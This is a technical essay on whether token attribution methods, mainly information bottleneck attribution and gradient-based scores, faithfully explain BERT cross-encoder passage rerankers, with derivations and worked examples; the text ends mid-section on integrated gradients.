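# Faithfulness of attribution methods for neural passage rerankers

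## What a passage reranker computes and what it means to explain it faithfully

A passage reranker reorders the passages returned by a faster initial search, putting the most relevant first. Search engines use rerankers, as do systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved text. The most accurate type, the cross-encoder, reads the query and one passage as a single sequence and returns a single relevance score. It computes this score using hundreds of millions of learned weights, and the score does not show which words were responsible for it.

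Attribution methods give each token (a word or piece of a word) a number for its contribution to the score, usually shown as shades of colour over the text. Some methods add noise inside the network, some use its gradients, and others fit a simpler model that approximates it. The coloured words often look sensible, but that doesn't show that they match what the model computed, and there is little settled knowledge to check them against. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanisms behind these models' predictions as poorly understood, seven years after the first such models appeared.

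### The first stage: BM25

A collection can hold millions of passages, and running a large neural network over all of them for every query would be far too slow. Most systems therefore begin with keyword search. The usual formula is BM25, which *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, gives for a query *q* and a passage *d* as

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

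The sum runs over the words *t* that occur in both. The logarithm measures rarity, where *N* is the number of passages in the collection and df(*t*) is the number that contain *t*. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them gets a weight of about 9.1 (with natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in a million gets about 2.1. The second fraction measures repetition, where tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly further repetitions stop mattering. At *k*₁ = 1.2, a common setting, and in a passage of average length, one occurrence gives a factor of 1, two give 1.375, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The length of the passage is *l*<sub>d</sub>, the average length in the collection is *L*, and *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the formula discounts long passages.

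BM25 needs no separate explanation because its score is the exact sum of a number for each matching word. But it matches only identical words, sometimes after stripping suffixes, so in the survey's example, a search for "tragic love story" misses a text about "star-crossed lovers".

The reranker inherits this limit. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) notes that every BM25 candidate must contain at least one query word, and *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) notes that reranking can do no better than the recall of the top 1,000, meaning the share of relevant passages that made the list. *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues) reports a recall of 0.848 at 1,000 candidates on a subset of 105 queries, so no reranker could recover the remaining 15% or so of relevant passages. BM25 filtering also makes it harder to tell whether rerankers rely on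 matching words, because every passage they score already shares at least one word with the query.

Most of the rerankers in this literature were trained on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short web passages, averaging 56 words, and real questions from Bing's search logs. Its training set has about 503,000 queries. Human annotators marked roughly one relevant passage for each query and left most of the others unchecked. The negative training examples come from BM25 results that weren't marked relevant, so some of them may well answer the question.

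### The second stage: a cross-encoder

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, built the second stage from BERT, a language model that Google had first trained on unlabelled text by hiding words and having the model predict them. Their reranker now goes by the name monoBERT, and it is the model that most attribution studies explain. For each of the 1,000 candidates it receives one sequence:

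`[CLS] query [SEP] passage [SEP]`

The special tokens [SEP] and [CLS] are not words. [SEP] marks the end of the query and the end of the passage, and [CLS] is a placeholder that the model uses at the last step. Nogueira and Cho truncate queries to 64 tokens and the whole sequence to 512. The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. In a passage on acidity that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, "alkaline" becomes "al", "##kali" and "##ne", so an attribution method gives that one word three scores.

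Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, formed by adding three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the query or the passage. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the large version of BERT. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sequence, including those on the other side of the [SEP]. The layer computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so "water" in the query may draw heavily on "water" in the passage and hardly at all on "the". A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps on the results. The vector in the position of "water" carries some information about the surrounding words after one layer, and after 24 it may carry much more about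 the rest of the sequence than about "water", so nobody can determine a token's contribution from its final vector.

After the final transformer layer, the model keeps only the [CLS] vector, and one more layer turns it into *s*, the probability that the passage is relevant to the query. During training, the loss is −log *s* for a relevant passage and −log(1 − *s*) for an irrelevant one, so a score of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03 if the passage is labeled relevant and 3.5 if it is not. The model scores each passage without access to the other 999, and the system then sorts all 1,000 by score.

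### Measuring the quality of an order

MS MARCO's official measure is MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank. For each query it takes 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appears in the top ten, and averages over queries. With first relevant passages at ranks 1, 4 and 25 on three queries:

MRR@10 = (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.417

On MS MARCO's development queries, Nogueira and Cho measured an MRR@10 of 0.167 for untuned BM25, 0.347 for a reranker built on BERT-base and 0.365 for one built on BERT-large. Both rerankers more than doubled BM25's score, which was a big improvement at the time, and cross-encoders have been a standard second stage in retrieval since.

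Where assessors have graded many passages per query, researchers prefer nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain. A passage with relevance grade *r* at rank *i* earns (2<sup>r</sup> − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1). The measure adds up these gains over the top ten and divides by the sum for the best possible order. If the only relevant passages have grades 3 and 2 and the reranker puts them at ranks 1 and 3:

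nDCG@10 = (7/1 + 3/2) / (7/1 + 3/1.585) ≈ 0.956

TREC, an evaluation campaign run by the US standards institute NIST, supplied such grades for MS MARCO passages. In 2019, its assessors judged about 215 passages for each of 43 queries on a four-point scale. MRR and nDCG depend on the scores only through the order they produce, so halving every score would leave both measures unchanged.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

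An attribution is the number a method gives a token for its contribution to one output of the model. In their survey *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call feature attribution the most popular explanation technique and note that most attribution methods were developed for classifiers and later applied to ranking.

BM25's formula adds up a contribution from each query term, but a cross-encoder's score is not a sum over tokens. Suppose a passage on boiling eggs contains both "seven minutes" and "7 min", and the reranker needs only one of them. Deleting either phrase leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers it sharply. One could call each phrase unimportant, since deleting it alone has no effect, or give each half the credit. Any method that assigns one number per token has to settle such cases by convention, and methods use different conventions.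 Two attribution maps can therefore disagree without either containing a computational mistake, and a sound derivation does not guarantee that a method's map describes the model well.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written reasons can produce fluent reasons for a model's decision that may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than any alternative. In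 search, the harm is usually smaller but similar, since an engineer who trusts a convincing but unfaithful attribution map of a ranking error may repair something that was not broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an attribution map's faithfulness by how well it agrees with human annotations. People do not know how the model arrived at its score; if they did, they would not need the explanation. When annotators mark the words that make a passage relevant, they are marking what a model *should* use.

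For the query "how long to boil an egg" and a passage that begins "Boil the egg for seven minutes", annotators will mark "seven minutes". If the reranker scored the passage highly only because "boil" and "egg" appear near its start, a map that correctly highlights those two words agrees less with the annotators than a map that wrongly highlights "seven minutes". Using more annotators, or more careful ones, would not fix this. The problem is worse when the reranker puts an irrelevant passage first, because annotators then have nothing to mark, and these are the errors an engineer most wants explained.

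Measuring whether explanations help people at their work also fails to test faithfulness, because unfaithful explanations can help too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

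The alternative is to test an explanation against the model's own behaviour, and every such test rests on some assumption about what reasoning is. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. Taken strictly this is hard to accept, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by quite different steps.
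- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation should not jump when the input barely changes. Text makes this awkward to apply, because words are discrete and cannot change by a tiny amount.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently of one another. This is the assumption behind heat maps, and it supports the removal test: delete the tokens with the highest attributions and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and the two phrases about seven minutes violate it.

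They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems right, though they don't settle how much faithfulness is enough, and they leave it to the field to define the scale.

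### A score, a margin or an order

Faithfulness is always faithfulness to some output, and with a reranker there is more than one candidate. Anand and colleagues distinguish pointwise explanations, which concern the model's decision on a single passage, pairwise ones, which concern its preference for one passage over another, and listwise ones, which cover the whole ranking. (The same three words also describe ways of training rerankers. monoBERT's training is pointwise, but one can still ask for a listwise explanation of the order it produces.)

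An invented example shows how they differ. A passage P scores 0.97 for the egg query, and deleting the token "minutes" lowers the score to 0.93. P appears in two candidate lists, drawn from different collections, and in each list only one other passage scores close to it.

| Invented figures | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of P, full text | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Score of P without "minutes" | 0.93 | 0.93 |
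| Score of the rival | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Margin of P over the rival, before and after | +0.02, −0.02 | +0.09, +0.05 |
| Rank of P, before and after | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Deleting "minutes" lowers P's score by 0.04 in both lists, because the reranker never compares P with the other passages. An explanation of P's score would therefore give "minutes" the same number in both. But in list A the deletion moves P from first to second, which halves the reciprocal rank if P is the only relevant passage, while in list B it doesn't change the order.

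Query tokens widen the gap because they are part of every input. If deleting "egg" from the query lowers P's score from 0.97 to 0.70 and the score of its rival in list A from 0.95 to 0.68, then "egg" is by far the most important token for P's score but contributes nothing to the margin. A map that shades "egg" darkest is correct about P's score, but it doesn't show a user why P beat the rival.

Even for a single score, the measured effect of a deletion depends on the scale. The drop from 0.97 to 0.93 is 0.04 in probability and 0.89 in log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 is also 0.04 in probability but only 0.16 in log-odds. Passages have the same order on both scales, but which of two deletions has the larger effect can depend on the scale.

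Scores in real rankings can be very close. Anand and colleagues show a ranking for "can you do yoga from a chair" in which the top five passages score between 9.37 and 9.29, so a deletion that lowered the first passage's score by only 0.05 would drop it to second place. *RankingSHAP* (2024) explains the ranking itself because an attribution for one document's score takes no account of the other documents in the list. A passage's score can also change without affecting its rank. Jiang and colleagues could remove up to 22.5% of the tokens of the top-ranked passage, on average, before it lost its place. Over that range, an explanation of the score has to account for changes that an explanation of the rank does not.

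## Attribution by information bottleneck

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) explains the score of one passage at a time. It keeps the trained reranker's weights fixed, mixes noise into the token vectors at one layer, and searches for the most noise under which the prediction still holds. Positions that can take less noise get higher attributions.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) developed the method for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow*. In their opening example, pixels on monkeys' faces carry up to 3 bits each, while those on a tree carry almost none. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied it to BERT classifiers for sentiment, news topics and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). In their reranking study, Jiang and colleagues then applied it to the BERT-large version of monoBERT,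 where it beat two older methods in a removal test.

### Noise in the middle of the network

Call the output of the chosen layer *X*. For a query and passage of 70 tokens, BERT-large produces 70 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so *X* has 71,680 dimensions. *T* is the noisy version that the later layers receive, and *Y* is the label, relevant or not relevant. IBA looks for the *T* that maximises

$$I(Y;T)-\beta\,I(X;T)$$

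Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high when *T* still predicts the label. The second term penalizes all the information *T* retains about *X*, with weight β. A larger β makes the bottleneck narrower.

IBA builds *T* by blending the layer's output with noise ε:

$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\varepsilon$$

Each of the 71,680 dimensions has its own weight μ between 0 and 1, and the circled dot denotes elementwise multiplication. A dimension's value passes through unchanged when μ = 1 and is replaced entirely by noise when μ = 0.

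The noise comes from a normal distribution with the dimension's mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over many inputs. At μ = 0, the next layer therefore receives a typical value for that dimension, unrelated to the current text. Replacing the dimension with zero would be cruder, because the next layer may rarely receive zero there. The match is rougher when μ is between 0 and 1. At μ = 0.5, half the signal plus half the independent noise has only half the usual variance, and Schulz and colleagues warn that in general neither the mean nor the variance of *T* equals that of *X*.

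### The price of one dimension

Mutual information is an average over inputs:

$$I(X;T)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(T|X)\,\|\,P(T))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. *P*(*T*|*X*) is the distribution of the noisy values *T* for one particular input *X*, and *P*(*T*) is their distribution over all inputs. If these two distributions are identical, *T* gives no information about the input text.

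Computing *P*(*T*) exactly is impossible because it would require integrating over every possible text. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution *Q*(*T*), which treats every dimension as independent and normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. They justify the normal shape by observing that the outputs of linear and convolutional layers tend to be roughly normal, but concede that independence does not hold in general.

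The substitution errs in a known direction. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*t*) inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into two parts:

$$I(X;T)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(T|X)\,\|\,Q(T))\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(T)\,\|\,Q(T))$$

The second part is a divergence, so it can't be negative, and dropping it can only make the result too large. The first part is therefore an upper bound on the information. (Both papers by Jiang and colleagues print the dropped term with *P* and *Q* swapped, which leaves the inequality intact.)

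Both distributions in the first part are normal once *x*, the value of one dimension for one text, is fixed. The noisy value has mean μ*x* + (1 − μ)*m* and standard deviation (1 − μ)*s*. For two normal distributions with means *a* and *b* and standard deviations *p* and *q*, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{q}{p}+\frac{p^2+(a-b)^2}{2q^2}-\frac12$$

Here *q*/*p* = 1/(1 − μ) and *a* − *b* = μ(*x* − *m*). Writing *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s* for the standardised activation, the number of standard deviations by which the value departs from its mean, makes *s* cancel. The cost of one dimension is then

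$$c(\mu,z)=-\ln(1-\mu)+\frac{(1-\mu)^2+\mu^2z^2}{2}-\frac12$$

For *z* = 1 and μ = 0.5, this gives 0.693 + (0.25 + 0.25)/2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.44 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Weight μ | Cost at *z* = 1 (nats) | Cost at *z* = 3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.9933 | 5.00 | 8.95 |

The penalty is zero only at μ = 0 and grows without limit as μ approaches 1. It is larger for an unusual value than for an average one, because an unusual value carries more information about the input text. A token's attribution is the sum of these penalties over all the dimensions of its vector.

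### Fitting the mask to one query and passage

The weights μ form a mask over the layer, and IBA fits a new mask for every query–passage pair. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\beta\sum c(\mu,z)$$

where the sum runs over all dimensions and the first term is the reranker's training loss (the cross-entropy), computed on the score under noise. The cross-entropy stands in for *I*(*Y*;*T*), since lowering it raises a lower bound on that quantity.

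IBA keeps μ between 0 and 1 by setting μ = 1/(1 + e<sup>−α</sup>) and adjusting α. In the reranking study, Jiang and colleagues start every α at 5, which makes μ 0.9933, the value in the table, so the model begins with almost no noise. They then take 10 optimisation steps and run 10 copies of the input with different noise at each step, for a total of 100 noisy runs per map.

Ten steps is a short schedule, but it seems to be just long enough to close a dimension that the prediction does not use at all. Schulz and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 1, and Adam seldom moves a parameter much further than its learning rate in one step. Ten steps can therefore take α from 5 to about −5, where μ is 0.0067 and the information penalty at *z* = 1 is below 0.0001 nats.

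The weight β on the information term is harder to set. At the start, the 70-token pair carries about 71,680 × 5 ≈ 358,000 nats, while a score of 0.97 gives a cross-entropy of only 0.03. With β near 1, the optimiser would remove all the information regardless of the effect on the prediction. Jiang and colleagues choose β near 10 times the ratio of cross-entropy to information, which initially makes the information term about ten times as large as the cross-entropy. In the classification experiments, they had used 10<sup>−5</sup> for most datasets and 10<sup>−4</sup> for one small entailment set.

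If β is too small, the mask stays open and the map stops depending on what matters for the prediction. When every μ is still at 0.9933, each dimension's information term is about 4.5 + 0.49*z*², so the tokens with the most unusual vectors get the highest attributions whatever the task. Jiang and colleagues saw this on film reviews, where at β of 10<sup>−6</sup> or less the map did about as well in a removal test as the raw values of *X*.

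The rule for β may also make maps hard to compare across passages. The cross-entropy of a relevant passage is more than a hundred times as high at a score of 0.03 as at 0.97. If the rule sets β separately for each query-passage pair, β rises by about the same factor, and the same number of nats no longer means the same thing in the two maps. The reranking study does not report whether it used one value of β for all passages.

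The method is fast enough to be practical for single passages. Jiang and colleagues needed about 10 hours to explain 25,000 BERT classifications on one type of consumer graphics card, or 1.4 seconds per attribution map. At that speed, mapping all 1,000 candidates for one query would take 24 minutes, and longer with BERT-large.

### The map for "ph of water"

The reranking study's example starts with a real search query, "what is the ph of water mean". The relevant passage explains that the pH scale runs from 0 to 14, with values below 7 acidic and values above 7 alkaline, and that water is neutral because its pH is 7.

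IBA highlights "ph" and "water", which occur in both the query and the passage and would also be counted by BM25. It also highlights "acid" and "neutral", which do not occur in the query. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that monoBERT has learned semantic relatedness in addition to word matching.

The other examples have the same pattern. For a question about how much the NRA gave to Congress, the map marks "much" in the query and "number", "million" and the dollar sign in the passage. For a question about which of two painkillers is stronger, it marks "stronger" in the query and "vs" and "roughly equivalent" in the passage.

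These maps are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since someone who knows what the passages are about would probably have marked similar words. But IBA may highlight a position because of information that came from the surrounding words. In the passage on acidity, "neutral" comes right after the statement that water has a pH level of 7. Jiang and colleagues do much of their analysis with the bottleneck after layer 16, which they chose by a removal test. By that layer, the vector at "neutral" may have collected information from "water", "ph" and "7". IBA would then highlight the position even if the word "neutral" itself hardly mattered, and the map would look the same as if it had.

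### What a score near zero guarantees

The firmest claim that Schulz and colleagues make for IBA is that information from a position with zero attribution is not necessary for the prediction. IBA's estimate of the information passing through each position is an upper bound, so if the estimate is zero, the true amount is zero too. The later layers received only noise from that position, and the prediction still held.

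This applies to all the low-scoring positions together, because the mask adds noise to them at the same time. Deleting one phrase at a time gives a weaker result. In the passage on boiling eggs, it makes both "seven minutes" and "7 min" look dispensable. IBA can't block the information from both phrases and still preserve the score, so at least one of them must keep some information.

When two phrases in a passage carry the same information, the choice of which one the mask keeps may be arbitrary. If it keeps "seven minutes" and blocks "7 min", the second phrase gets an attribution near zero, although the unmodified reranker may use both. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that information from a region with zero attribution "might still be used when no noise is added". They also note that the mask may discard some of the evidence in images with several copies of the same object, and that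 the map can vary slightly between runs even with a single object.

The guarantee also holds only if the model still makes the same prediction after the noise is added. When Schulz and colleagues raised β to the highest of five settings on the ResNet-50 image classifier, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 42.7%. If the prediction changes, a low attribution means only that the optimisation removed the information.

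High attributions have no comparable guarantee, because an upper bound can be far above the true value. Suppose that all 1,024 dimensions of one token's vector held the same number, that this number was normally distributed across texts, and that every μ was 0.5. The later layers would receive 1,024 noisy copies of the number, which together carry about 3.5 nats. IBA would count an average of 0.44 nats for each copy, for a total of 454. Real vectors are far less repetitive, but their dimensions do correlate, and a token whose dimensions are strongly correlated gets too high an attribution compared with one whose dimensions are not.

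I would be wary of any conclusion that rests on the absolute size of an IBA score; the ranking of tokens within one map is safer to use. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an advantage because they allow comparison between inputs and between models. But in their ResNet-50 results, a tenfold increase in β cut the average information per dimension from 0.248 to 0.098, while accuracy with the fitted masks fell only from 100% to 98.4%. The masks at both settings were sufficient for nearly every image, although those at the lower β let through two and a half times as much information. Schulz and colleagues also list an average of 2.5 per dimension for the unfitted mask at α = 5, where the formula can't give less than 4.5 nats for any activation, and they do not explain the difference.

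### Evidence for and against relevance

An IBA attribution is never negative. It measures how much information passes through a position but doesn't show whether that information raised or lowered the score, whereas gradient methods at least produce a sign.

The fitting procedure makes this worse because it uses the label. Suppose the egg query retrieves a passage that begins "Boil an ostrich egg for ninety minutes", the label is "relevant", and the word "ostrich" lowers the reranker's score. Adding noise to "ostrich" then improves both parts of the loss, because it raises the score and lets less information through. The attribution for "ostrich" ends near zero, like those for "an" and "for", although the word strongly affects the score without noise.

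Schulz and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. With masks fitted at their preferred β, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76.0% to 98.4%. They attribute the gain to the masks suppressing evidence against the correct class. They also trained a second network to predict the mask from the image's features, without the image's label, and with those masks the accuracy fell to 66.0% at the same β. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fitting the mask to the known answer.

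For a reranker, the map may therefore explain a score that the model did not produce. If a relevant passage scored 0.40, the mask can push the score towards 1, and the map then shows what would be enough for the higher score. An engineer who wants to know why the passage scored only 0.40 needs the evidence that the mask removed. Fitting a second mask to the label "not relevant" might recover some of that evidence, but Jiang and colleagues do not report trying this.

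Jiang and colleagues also leave unclear which label they used in their maps for whole rankings. They define the label as 1 for a relevant passage and 0 otherwise, and they compute maps for the top 50 passages of each of 105 queries. Since only about one passage per query is marked relevant, taking this definition literally means that nearly all these maps explain a prediction of "not relevant" for passages that monoBERT ranked near the top. They may have used the label "relevant" throughout, which would make more sense, but they do not say so explicitly.

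Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, present a later variant that needs no labels. They explain CLIP, a model that turns an image and a caption into one vector each and compares the two, by putting a bottleneck in each encoder. Instead of using cross-entropy, the text mask maximises the cosine similarity between the noisy caption's vector and the image's vector, and the image mask maximises the similarity between the noisy image's vector and the caption's vector.

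This is probably the closest to retrieval of the bottleneck variants since 2023, apart from work that masks attention. It would apply directly to search systems that encode query and passage separately. A cross-encoder has no separate query vector to compare with, so the target would have to be its own original score. Penalising the noisy score for moving away from 0.40 in either direction would also protect "ostrich", since closing that position would push the score too high. Maximising similarity, as Wang and colleagues do, still favours masks that hide evidence of a mismatch.

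### From a hidden position to a word

IBA scores positions in a hidden layer, but the coloured map shows those scores on words. For images, Schulz and colleagues justify transferring the scores to the input on the grounds that each location in a convolutional layer depends on a patch of the image around it, so they can resize the layer's map to fit the image. BERT needs no resizing because every layer keeps one vector per token, and Jiang and colleagues give each word the attribution of its position. But attention lets every position draw on the whole sequence, so a token's vector is not tied to the nearby text in the same way.

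After layer 24, monoBERT computes the score from the [CLS] vector alone. A perfectly fitted bottleneck there would assign all the attribution to [CLS] and none to the words. That would be correct for the positions but would not show which words mattered. The maps in the reranking study do rank [CLS] highest at that layer.

After layer 24, only the [CLS] position can affect the score, but Jiang and colleagues' lists of the 20 most important tokens must still include at least 19 other positions. They report that these lie mostly in the middle of the passage, whereas the top tokens in the other layers cluster near its start. Since these other positions can't affect the score after layer 24, the pattern there must come from the method or the vectors it was applied to.

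#### Moving the bottleneck to the input

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, argue that IBA measures the information in latent features (values inside the network) and only approximates the information in the inputs, by stretching and averaging the layer's map. They find that putting the bottleneck on an early layer to avoid this causes a different problem, because the normal approximation *Q* fits early layers badly. IBA then overestimates the information there, and the optimiser adds too much noise. As they move the bottleneck towards the first layer of an image network, the broom in their example picture fades from the map and the attribution spreads evenly over the picture.

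Their alternative, InputIBA, works in three stages:

1. It runs ordinary IBA at a deep layer, where the approximation is better.
2. It searches for a mask on the input that produces the same distribution of values at that deep layer. A second network, trained to tell the two distributions apart, guides the search.
3. It fits a final mask Λ on the input, using the mask from the second stage to decide what each input feature should cost.

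With *g* for the share of a feature that the second stage kept, the cost of one input dimension becomes

$$\ln\frac{1-g\Lambda}{1-\Lambda}+\frac{(1-\Lambda)^2+z^2(\Lambda-g\Lambda)^2}{2(1-g\Lambda)^2}-\frac12$$

For *g* = 0 this is the same formula as before, with Λ in place of μ. At Λ = 0.5 and *z* = 1, the penalty is 0.44 nats for a feature that the deep layer did not need (*g* = 0) and 0.013 nats for one with *g* = 0.9. The penalty is therefore close to zero for features that feed the informative part of the deep layer, and it applies in full to the rest. The final map displays Λ itself.

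Zhang and colleagues tested this on text with a four-layer LSTM, a network that reads word by word and carries a running summary forward. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a collection of 50,000 reviews. They put the deep bottleneck after the last layer with β = 15, and the input bottleneck on the word vectors with β = 30 and 30 optimisation steps. On a review that calls a film "easily and clearly the best", ordinary IBA gave high attributions to all the words, while InputIBA picked out a smaller set that they judge relevant. When they masked random words and compared the change in output with the attributions, InputIBA had the higher correlation as long as they masked less than half the text. They present these results as curves, without a table.

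The comparison may be unfair to ordinary IBA. The appendix gives a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for the deep bottleneck of the LSTM, against 1 in the original method. If α starts at 5 and Adam moves it by about the learning rate at each step, μ would need about 100,000 steps to fall to 0.5. A mask that has hardly changed lets everything through, and the map then highlights every word. The paper gives the same learning rate for another component, so the figure may be a misprint. Either way, the failure on the LSTM is weak evidence that IBA fails on text in general.

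An LSTM is also a harder case than BERT. Its vector at each word summarises everything up to that point, and the network may overwrite the word itself within a few steps. In BERT, each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so information about the original token can pass directly to later layers. When Jiang and colleagues tried all 12 layers of a BERT sentiment classifier in a removal test, only layers 8 and 9 did better than layer 1. They suggest this is because the tokens are still distinct at layer 1. Overestimation in early layers evidently didn't ruin the maps in that case.

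#### How much of the word remains in its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a hidden vector can still be traced to its input token. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a function to recover a token's input vector from its hidden vector. They counted the hidden vector as identifiable if, among the input vectors in the same sequence, the one nearest to the function's output belonged to the right token.

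Tokens largely kept their identity, but less so with depth, and vectors in the later layers did not always represent their own words. This gives some support to colouring each word by the attribution at its position, even in a map from layer 16 of 24.

However, the vector of "neutral" can contain enough information about "neutral" to distinguish it from some 60 neighbours and still consist largely of other information. Brunner and colleagues therefore also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden vector. They found strong mixing. A token's contribution to its own vector fell steadily from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. Most of the rest came from nearby tokens.

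A token can be the largest contributor to its own vector and still supply only a small part of it. As a hypothetical example, suppose "neutral" supplied 10% of its vector in a sequence of 58 tokens and the other tokens shared the rest equally. Each of the others would supply about 1.6%, so "neutral" would contribute about six times as much as any other token, but 90% of the vector would still come from elsewhere. IBA measures how much of the vector has to pass through the bottleneck, and it cannot separate the 10% from the 90%.

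The local mixing that Brunner and colleagues found suggests that IBA maps locate phrases better than individual words. A highlight on "neutral" probably means that something in or near the phrase "ph level of 7" mattered. It is weaker evidence that monoBERT linked the meaning of "neutral" to the query. Brunner and colleagues also studied BERT-base before any training on relevance, using sentence pairs instead of queries and passages, so monoBERT may mix its tokens more or less.

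One could trace the mixing and redistribute the attributions. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses token attributions to shorten prompts, describes a tracing method called GlobEnc. For each layer, GlobEnc measures the length of the vector that every token contributes to every other, then combines these measurements across layers to trace a hidden position back to the input. Suppose that the position of "neutral" has an attribution of 300 nats after layer 16, and that 30% of its vector traces back to "neutral" and 25% to "7". A proportional split would pass 90 nats to "neutral" and 75 to "7", and the other positions would add their own shares. This would credit "7" more fairly, but it assumes that the part of the vector that affects the score has the same mixture of sources as the whole vector. If the score depends on a few dimensions that "7" alone had filled, all 300 nats belong to "7", but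 the split would still give it only 75.

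## Gradients and attention weights as token scores

IBA has to fit a new mask for every query–passage pair. Two older kinds of token score, gradients and attention weights, need less computation. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and attention weights require no extra passes because the model computes them anyway. However, neither a gradient nor an attention weight is the same thing as a token's contribution to the reranker's score.

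### The slope of the score

The gradient of the score with respect to one input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In BERT-large a token enters the network as 1,024 numbers, so it has 1,024 gradients. A common way to get one score per token is to multiply each gradient by its input number and add up the products. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces this to linear models, where people inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value.

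With a reranker, the gradient nearly vanishes where the model is most certain. The probability of relevance is *s* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where *z* is the logit, another name for the log-odds. For any input number *x*<sub>i</sub>, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=s(1-s)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, where *s* is 0.9975, or at −6. For such confident predictions, every token's gradient is about a hundredth of what it would be at a logit of 0, which makes every token seem unimportant.

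This factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their order within one map, and taking the gradient of *z* instead of *s* removes it. Flat regions deeper in the network are harder to avoid. Vast and colleagues (2026) write the last step of a BERT cross-encoder as two layers with a tanh between them. The slope of tanh is 1 at 0 but only 0.01 at 3. If "water" has pushed one unit to 3, that unit hardly responds to small changes in "water", while another unit near 0 still responds fully to some minor word, which can change the order of the tokens.

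Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem, known as saturation, with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output depends entirely on *x*. The same happens with the passage that contains both "seven minutes" and "7 min". Let *a* and *b* be 1 if the corresponding phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and let the score be *a* + *b* − *ab*, so that either phrase is enough for the full score. When both are present, the gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b* = 0, and the gradient with respect to *b* is 1 − *a* = 0.

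### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a path. The path starts at a neutral input *x*′, also called the baseline, and runs in a straight line to the real input *x*. For input number *i*, the integrated gradient is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

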